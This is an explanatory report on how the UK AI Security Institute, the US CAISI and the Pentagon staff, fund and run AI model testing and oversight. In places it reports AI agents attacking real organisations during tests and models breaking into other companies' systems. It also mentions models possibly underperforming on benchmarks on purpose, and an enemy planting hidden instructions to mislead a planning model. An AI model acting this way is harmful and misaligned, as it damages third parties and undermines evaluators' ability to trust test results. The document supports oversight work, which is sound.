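The Taskforce hired researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and research groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. It also took on people who kept their jobs elsewhere, and worked with outside organisations. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. ARC Evals, which had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, agreed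 to work with the team on dangerous capabilities, and the security company Trail of Bits agreed to work with it on cyber risks.

Cyber Command had relied on a single host, the NSA, whereas the Taskforce borrowed expertise from 11 partner organisations, as Hogarth wrote in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. If one partner withdrew, the Taskforce would lose some expertise but could carry on. It depended much more heavily on the AI companies, because only they could provide their unreleased models.

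### Competing with AI companies for staff

Persuading leading AI researchers to join the government was the hardest part of building the Taskforce, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Pay at AI companies had "ballooned", and they also offered prestige and a chance to learn from the best people in the field.

A government department can add special allowances to civil service salaries, but it will rarely match the pay at a leading AI company. The Taskforce therefore promised researchers what they would miss most if they left industry, which was the resources for safety work that they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. These included access to those companies' models and enough computing power to retrain models and study their internals. The Taskforce also helped set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. It offered influence as well,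 since a researcher's results might reach the prime minister within days.

Part-time posts and secondments made the decision to join easier. A professor who keeps a university job risks little, and a secondee has an employer to return to. But both have other commitments, and a secondee may have to leave just after learning how the team works.

Although it was compared to the Vaccine Taskforce, the new team had to follow the same rules as the rest of government. The department's most senior official was responsible for the team's spending, and the Treasury's usual controls applied. Staff were subject to the department's policy on conflicts of interest and, when they left, to the rules on which jobs former officials may take. The US Space Development Agency moved fast partly because it had its own purchasing powers, whereas the British team's speed probably owed more to political backing and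 a few very good early hires.

Researchers who handle GCHQ's secrets also need a clearance. But much of AISI's work concerns commercial models, and its researchers publish a good deal of it, so someone could presumably do useful work there before getting the highest clearance.

### Staff and money in 2026

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was later renamed the AI Security Institute. In mid-2026 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It also said it was putting more than £15 million into research grants. Its other staff worked on policy, operations and strategy, and some had come from the prime minister's office or the national security agencies.

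In three years, the British government went from one experienced frontier researcher to more than 100 technical staff. The institute's description leaves out total headcount, salary bands and turnover. Turnover matters most for judging whether the team can last, because the institute, like cyber forces, must hire more people when staff leave sooner. Parliament would need all three figures to judge whether AISI's pay and contracts work.

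AISI's leadership has changed a lot. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was interim director in mid-2026, and Henry de Zoete was in charge by September. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team before joining the Taskforce in 2023, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. At the end of September 2026 she left both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

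AISI kept its links to the centre of government after these changes. In August, Ilott took charge of a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), and Leung became the taskforce's security adviser. AISI's directors still write directly to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI published that letter on 30 November. The same day, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

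### From "Safety" to "Security"

The government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But the institute's remit had included both safety and security from the start.

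The clearest change was that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* by ADS Group, the trade body for defence and aerospace companies. This narrowed its work, because in 2023 the Taskforce had hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, and planned a range of social tests. AISI still does some research on AI's effects on society, including how AI could influence people's views, and has published large experiments on persuasion in *Science*.

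The new name also fitted AISI's existing links with the intelligence agencies. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, and a deputy national security adviser both joined the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023. In 2025 the government said AISI would work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed research programme, and draw on GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC knows how real attackers behave and how a well-run company protects itself, and AISI's testers need that knowledge to build realistic tests.

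The Ministry of Defence is less visible in AISI's public work. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI worked with "the national security community and government experts", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. That presumably includes the ministry. But AISI studies the risks of general models, which is a different job from military AI assurance.

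### Access by agreement

No law requires an AI company to give AISI a model. In 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised the prime minister that they would give the Taskforce deep access to their models. By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had begun testing advanced models before release. But that May, MPs praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team while expressing "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported.

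AISI's access to models then improved without a law. A minister told the House of Lords that it had tested more than 30 models by January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A minister also told peers that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations given pre-release access to both Mythos and Fable, the Anthropic models that the US government restricted in June 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

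In return, companies get help from AISI, which can find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards in their models before criminals do and can draw on intelligence expertise that most companies lack. Companies can also tell customers and ministers that an outside body has tested their models. Some agreements go beyond testing, such as AISI's memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research.

The American export order in June showed that a company's promise may not be enough, because even a company that wants to keep working with AISI may have to obey its own government first. In the same Lords debate, a peer pointed out that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

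AISI can test open-weight models without an agreement because anyone can download and run them. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. The gap gives ministers a rough idea of how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone with suitable hardware. AISI cautioned that it might not predict how soon open models would match the leading models' more recent jumps.

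### What the tests took to build

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, chemistry and biology. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. To measure such a trend, an evaluator has to keep comparable tests for years and run them on each new model. It also needs engineers to maintain the software and specialists in several sciences. A team starting from scratch for each model could report individual scores but would struggle to show how fast models were improving.

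Tests of single skills also don't show whether a model can combine dozens of steps across a network, as a real attack requires. AISI therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

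AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, its hardest so far. Unlike most earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the model to find, and its designers followed many of the practices a careful company would use to protect itself. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

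Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI tested them. The table gives the results with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

At the median prices, running the models for all 23 successful runs would have cost less than $7,000. Building the range surely cost far more. If six people worked on it for five months and each cost £100,000 a year (invented numbers), their time alone would come to £250,000. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). It was referring to computing budgets, but the greater expense for Zero Energy was probably skilled labour.

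Running the test was demanding too. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours cannot fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several copies of the network at once. It had to isolate them, especially after agents attacked real people and organisations during its tests earlier in the year. Someone then had to examine hundreds of hours of the models' activity, because a pass or fail result would not show how they had approached the task. AISI concluded that they had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

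The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) discloses that a set-up error by the institute gave the models more access to the network at the start than intended. This weakens the result, because gaining initial access is part of an attack. The network also had no active defenders to notice the intruder and respond. Repeating the test from the intended starting point would show how much the error helped. The error is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed every time.

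The error got through despite five months of work and a review by the NCSC. A design review may not catch a mistake that someone makes later when setting up the network, so evaluators need people to check the test itself as well as the model. AISI has some of the staff for this. In a separate two-week exercise, its engineering, security and cyber teams used AI models to search a copy of its own research platform for weaknesses. AISI reported that they fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

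De Zoete wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI can still use Zero Energy to see which weaker models are catching up, but can no longer use it to tell the strongest ones apart. It will have to keep a team building new ranges, and each may be out of date soon after it is ready.

### Closeness to the companies

A tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. The government replies that close collaboration made it possible to test so many models. Both points are true. AISI published the Zero Energy report even though it was alarming, but this is a weak test of independence because the report agreed with OpenAI, which had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its own label for very high cyber capability. Better evidence would be AISI publicly contradicting a company that wanted to call its model safe.

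Critics also worry that people will leave AISI for the companies it tests. The best-documented recent case is that of Matt Clifford, an adviser rather than a member of staff, who was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and later the prime minister's AI adviser. In 2026 he took what MPs called a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards were in place.

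AISI cannot easily cut its ties with industry, because many of its best people, including Leung and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gained some of their experience at AI companies. The rules on outside jobs can delay or restrict a move back, but they can do less about a tester who softens a finding in the hope of a later job at the company being tested. Publishing detailed methods helps, because other experts can then spot a finding that seems too mild.

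In September 2026 Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked AISI in July for a meeting and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when members would be away. This may have been just poor administration, but a body that works closely with companies should find time for MPs.

### No power to stop a release

MPs made the strongest case for new powers in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's work but noted that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the absence of any legal right to model access or power to restrict or halt a release.

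Ministers had resisted giving AISI statutory powers. When asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer that October. Regulating at the point of use makes sense for an AI system that reads hospital scans, because a health regulator can check how hospitals use it, but it works less well for a model that can break into company networks, because criminals will not tell a regulator they are using it.

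A better argument against giving AISI itself a veto is that companies might share less with it. They now let its researchers see how they develop models, and might stop if anything they revealed could block a launch. Parliament could instead guarantee AISI access and leave launch decisions to ministers or a separate regulator. The committee also wants a government accountable to Parliament to make the final decisions.

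British law would have limited reach because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might launch elsewhere first, and attackers abroad could still use the model against British targets. The law would also need to set a minimum time for testing. AISI had four days for its cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and it published the results about two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

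## The American AI testing centre, from AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The United States founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce took the same name. Both tested models that companies agreed to share, and neither could stop a release. The American institute became part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and has since changed its name twice. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

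### Three names

Under President Biden, leading AI companies promised to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining about past regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security".

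The new remit nevertheless gave national security more weight. It concentrated on security risks and foreign AI, according to the think tank IFP. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre 17 tasks, from measurement science and voluntary standards to analysing global competition. IFP notes that the plan describes what agencies "should" do, so the tasks are not legally binding. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found security risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026.

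The third name resulted from an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which the White House (2026) published on 29 September 2026. The order directed the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By the next day the centre's careers page used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to the page, the 17 tasks from 2025 still applied, so this renaming probably changed the centre's work much less than the previous one.

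### Money and staff

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they count different things.

| Amount a year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most that Congress set aside for the centre in fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | That sum plus half of a two-year loan |
| $20 million | What a House bill would authorise |
| $27 million | What the administration requested for fiscal 2027 |

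The $10 million figure comes from the 2026 spending agreement, which provides "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government IT. IFP splits the loan between fiscal 2025 and 2026, and adds the $5 million for 2026 to that year's appropriation to get $15 million. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so $15 million was a fair figure for the summer, but $10 million may be closer to what the centre has had since.

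Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. AISI's £66 million is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is more than eight times $10 million, which fits the AP's statement that the centre gets about one-eighth of AISI's budget. It is nearly six times $15 million, the ratio in Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Public information on staff is vaguer. Transformer says that AISI has more than three times as many people as the American centre, which would have about 30 if Transformer was counting AISI's 100 or so technical staff. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for at most 42 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors. So the centre probably had a few dozen staff in the summer, and the AP reports that some people have left.

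Those few dozen people are divided among six teams. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists them as agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships with companies. That would be about five people per team, for work that can be slow. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure a single cyber range. In autumn 2026 the page said that none of the teams was hiring, and that staff had to be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. AISI's early recruits could often keep a university post or come on secondment. The American centre allows some similar arrangements, but mainly for people who are not employees.

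Transformer describes the technical talent on the centre's small staff as among the strongest in Washington. It names Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have reported flaws privately, so these credits are not a full measure of its work, but the difference is what one would expect when the centre has much less money and fewer people than AISI.

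### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns lost the post within days. The department confirmed the change on the record, thanked Burns, said it had decided to move in a different direction, and named Chris Fall as director.

The reason for Burns's removal is known only from press reports. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account that MeriTalk relayed. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer reports that Burns was dismissed four days into the job, but Mitchell's sources say that he was still going through the hiring process.

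If the Post's account is right, the Commerce Department and the White House had probably not discussed the appointment properly, because a candidate's last employer is easy to check. The dismissal may also have made recruitment harder. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a researcher from one of them now has to consider whether the White House might soon object to that company.

According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He knew how government science works but, unlike Burns, was not a frontier AI researcher.

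In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 responded to a problem that new models had made urgent that spring. After Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to a hurried meeting. Weeks later, according to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still had no access to the model.

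The order divides the work among several bodies. The table is based on the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Body | Main jobs under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws; help to design the tests and the voluntary framework |
| NSA | Help to design both; its director decides which models count as "covered" |
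| CISA | Direct civilian agencies' cyber defence; help local bodies get AI tools; help to design the tests and framework |
| NIST | Give advice on the tests and framework, on behalf of the Commerce Department |

If AI lets ten companies scan the same widely used program, they may all report the same flaw and leave other programs unchecked. Through the clearinghouse, the Treasury is supposed to coordinate the scanning with industry, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which fixes should go out first.

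The order does not name the centre. NIST's director must be consulted, but the NSA director decides on each model after consulting other officials, none of them from NIST.

Suppose a company is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the framework, it can ask the government to test the model against a classified benchmark. If the NSA director finds that the model exceeds the threshold, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The company and the government then choose those partners together. A partner might be a bank or an electricity company, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before the public release.

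Every step is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is about as long as the longest outside assessments that Charnock and colleagues found, so it would be generous by current standards if the government used all of it. Ninety days would have given testers time to design new tests for unexpected behaviour.

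The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be "covered". The centre's chemistry and biology team can still test such a model, but only if the company agrees, and the order creates no special process for these tests.

Another criticism, published by the Federation of American Scientists and written by Mingyan Liu, is that the order sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and a bank that did not get it could not tell why. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what each applicant does.

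### The order to stop publishing

A week after the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. The Standing's summary of the news, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), says that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials and that the halt was to last until the government had implemented the June order. The instruction is known only from press reports. The halt itself is better established, because the AP found five months later that the centre was still not publishing, and members of Congress had begun to ask why in August.

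There is a reasonable case for testing in secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers. Companies could also train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on a benchmark whose questions they had seen. The NSA knows about real attacks and undisclosed flaws, and could use them to build more realistic tests if it did not have to reveal them.

But secrecy also makes errors harder to find. AISI disclosed its own mistake in setting up the Zero Energy range, so outside experts could judge how much it mattered. Nobody outside government can do that for a classified test, and companies and researchers can't compare its results with their own.

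Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, supported the NSA's role but asked for publication to continue as far as possible. In his letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released on 26 June, he pointed out that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The case for secrecy is weakest for these models, because anyone, including China's intelligence services, can download and test them. The government could keep its attack methods and benchmark questions classified and still publish overall results, as AISI often does.

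### Withdrawing two Anthropic models

The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable came on 12 June, three days after the report on the centre's publications. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed them with an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. The department can issue such a letter quickly because it does not have to write a general rule first. The controls also took the models away from Americans, probably because Anthropic sells access over the internet and cannot easily keep out every foreign user.

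Accounts of the reason differ slightly. Mills says researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) cites concern about the models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. The two accounts are compatible, since a weak safeguard matters much more on a model that can do serious harm.

A decision like this depends on technical judgement. Suppose a researcher shows officials that Fable will write attack code if asked in a certain way. Testers would first need to find out whether the trick works reliably and whether the code would succeed against a defended network. They would then need to run the same tests on rival models, because withdrawing Fable achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Finally, someone would have to judge whether Anthropic could fix the safeguard before attackers could exploit the flaw.

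The centre had the staff to answer at least some of these questions, and it seems to have tested the model a few days before the model went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the centre played only a minor part in the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

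Transformer gives Lutnick a smaller part in the decision, although the centre belongs to his department. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) makes him more prominent, because he signed the letter and later led talks about access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Both accounts may be accurate, since Lutnick could have signed the letter without being the one who pushed for the decision.

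Withdrawing the models may have been the right decision, and the centre's results, which are secret, may have supported it. But no one had to ask for those results or explain setting them aside, so more staff and better tests alone would not have given the centre any influence.

### An acting director and an undisclosed framework

Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after taking over. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios, and a department official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned that it was temporary in its April statement, which presented Fall as the "next Director" with the scientific leadership the centre needed.

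Arvind Raman became acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in as head of NIST three weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the post was still vacant in November.

Raman now leads both NIST and the centre, just as one person heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, but NIST is far larger than the centre. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, and the centre's $10 million is about half of 1 per cent of that. An acting director with so much else to manage can keep the centre running, but has little time to recruit researchers or argue for it at the White House.

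On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finished designing the voluntary cyber tests, but did not immediately say what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss the tests that week. Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

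The companies may therefore know much about the framework, but it has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the testing the centre does and how much the NSA does. Transformer had reported in July that the centre would play a "crucial" role.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Its name recalls the Space Force, but it is not a military service. The president described its job as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Open Magazine reports that the task force also deals with industry and public groups.

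A coordinating task force can be small because the people who do the work stay in their own departments. The Space Force, by contrast, needed an act of Congress, took over thousands of people from the Air Force and has its own promotion system. Trump's announcement promised none of these things and gave the government no new AI testers, although officials who already test models may find it easier to learn what other departments are doing.

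In the same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. The president had also asked AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply, and a testing centre would be an obvious candidate to do this.

### Reporting to the White House

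The centre's formal position has not changed. Its careers page says it reports directly to the NIST director, but press reports from October and November describe a second line of authority to the White House.

The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed the plan. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost the job.

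In November, two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The two accounts are consistent, but it is unclear whether the three officials have moved or only report to new people.

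Supporters of the change say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support their case, because the centre was then inside NIST and had little effect on the year's most important AI decision. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decision-makers. AISI's direct access to the prime minister also helped it recruit senior people within weeks.

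Critics fear that political advisers will tone down findings that embarrass the president or the AI industry. An official who reports to Cairncross may hesitate to tell him that a model he wants released is dangerous. An informal arrangement makes this worse because Raman would still be formally responsible for a report that someone else had held back, and Congress might find no written instruction to examine.

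So far there is more evidence for the critics. According to press accounts, the White House has removed one director because of a former employer and stopped the centre from publishing. The promised benefits may still come, but the centre's teams were not hiring in the autumn. AISI's experience suggests that a testing body can be close to a head of government and still report alarming results in public. If the White House let the centre publish again, that would be an early sign that the American arrangement can work in the same way.

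### The House bill

The centre exists at the discretion of the executive branch. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee says it approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to none.

The House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the White House to include the centre's director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy. In June, that would have given Fall a right to attend, though not a vote. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council and decide whether to publish an evaluation, but would need a company's consent to reveal information it had supplied.

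The bill would not protect the director from dismissal. The Commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the text sets no fixed term, so the White House could presumably still have a director removed after four days. A director who wants to keep the job may be reluctant to publish against the president's wishes. The centre would gain no power to regulate, companies would still take part voluntarily, and the law would expire after five years.

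It could also create some confusion. The centre would have 180 days to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system", but the NSA already decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", using a classified threshold for cyber abilities. A product could be covered under one definition but not the other.

The committee disagreed mainly about money. The bill would authorise spending of $20 million a year but would not itself provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Transformer reports that a procedural rule was an obstacle to a higher figure. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 experts hired under special pay rules. The committee's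 chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more money, and IFP has called for $84 million a year.

The draft also allows the Commerce secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with national security research, or to the State or War departments. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with finding an American product unsafe.

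AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page tracking the bill, lists the committee vote as the latest step. To become law, the bill would still need to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. If that has not happened when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

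## Who tests AI inside the Pentagon

CAISI and AISI mainly test what a general model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A defence ministry must also decide whether a system built around that model is good enough for a particular job. In the Pentagon, a central AI office writes the guidance, the services and agencies do most of the testing, and a small independent office oversees tests of major weapons. In 2025 and 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the independent office's staff and told the central office to move faster.

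### From the laboratory to the field

Suppose an army division wants a language model to plan its supply convoys. Every evening 12 units report how much fuel, water and ammunition they have left. The model reads the reports and drafts the next day's plan, and three officers check it. (The division and its figures are invented.)

Testers first need a written description of the job. Here, the model must produce a plan within 20 minutes that the available trucks can carry out and that leaves no unit short. They then run it on 200 situations from old exercises and find a serious mistake in 12 of the plans, or 6 per cent. Even a perfect score would not have ruled out serious mistakes, because a model that makes them in 1.5 per cent of plans still has about a one in 20 chance of making none in 200.

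The old exercises also have to resemble the next war. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs* describes this problem at Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Maven at one point had 400 people labeling images, but much of its material showed deserts in Africa and the Middle East, so the system needed more work to perform as well elsewhere. Similarly, a convoy planner tested on desert roads might fail to plan for a frozen river.

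Next, the test includes the officers, because only the mistakes they miss can do harm. If they catch 60 per cent of the model's serious mistakes, 2.4 per cent of plans are issued with a serious mistake. If they are exhausted and catch only 30 per cent, the figure is 4.2 per cent. If officers planning by hand make serious mistakes in 3 per cent of plans, the model lowers that rate when the staff are rested but raises it when they are exhausted, even though its laboratory score is the same.

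An enemy will also try to mislead the model. It could send a false fuel report over a captured radio, or plant a document with hidden instructions to route convoys down a particular road. Testers have to try these tricks. They should also cut the connection without warning to see whether the officers can still plan by hand.

The division's real positions are secret, so the last tests have to take place on a classified network, with cleared staff and an official's permission to run the system there. The tools for those tests may be missing. In a GAO survey of ten parts of the Pentagon, the Marine Corps said that tools for checking AI were not available in the classified environment, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny.

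If a field exercise goes well, the division accepts the system on conditions, such as having two officers check every plan. When the supplier later updates the model, the new version may make fewer mistakes but different ones, which the officers have not learned to look for. Testers can repeat the 200 laboratory cases overnight, but they can't bring the staff back for a two-week exercise every month. A sensible compromise is to repeat the laboratory tests and the attacks after each update, and the exercise only when the results change noticeably.

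A model that ranks targets would go through the same stages, but a mistake that testers miss could kill civilians, so the standard would have to be much higher. Testers need about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that such mistakes occur in fewer than one case in 1,000.

### The central AI office

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to spread AI through the department. By February 2022 it had merged the center with three other bodies that dealt with data, analytics and digital services to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024).

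The new office's chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and the 2021 founding memo was meant to create an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In 2023 Pentagon leaders launched Task Force Lima inside the office to assess generative AI. DefenseScoop (2024) noted that language models made the military's usual testing even more complicated, partly because there were no agreed safety standards for AI.

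On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the office down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (CDAO 2025). Some analysts warned that its work could get less attention there. But Andrew Mapes, the office's deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that having the Pentagon's technology bodies under one official let the office move "much more quickly". Both could be right. The under secretary can help the office get a new system into use, but the office's chief now has to persuade that official before asking the deputy secretary to overrule a service that skipped a test.

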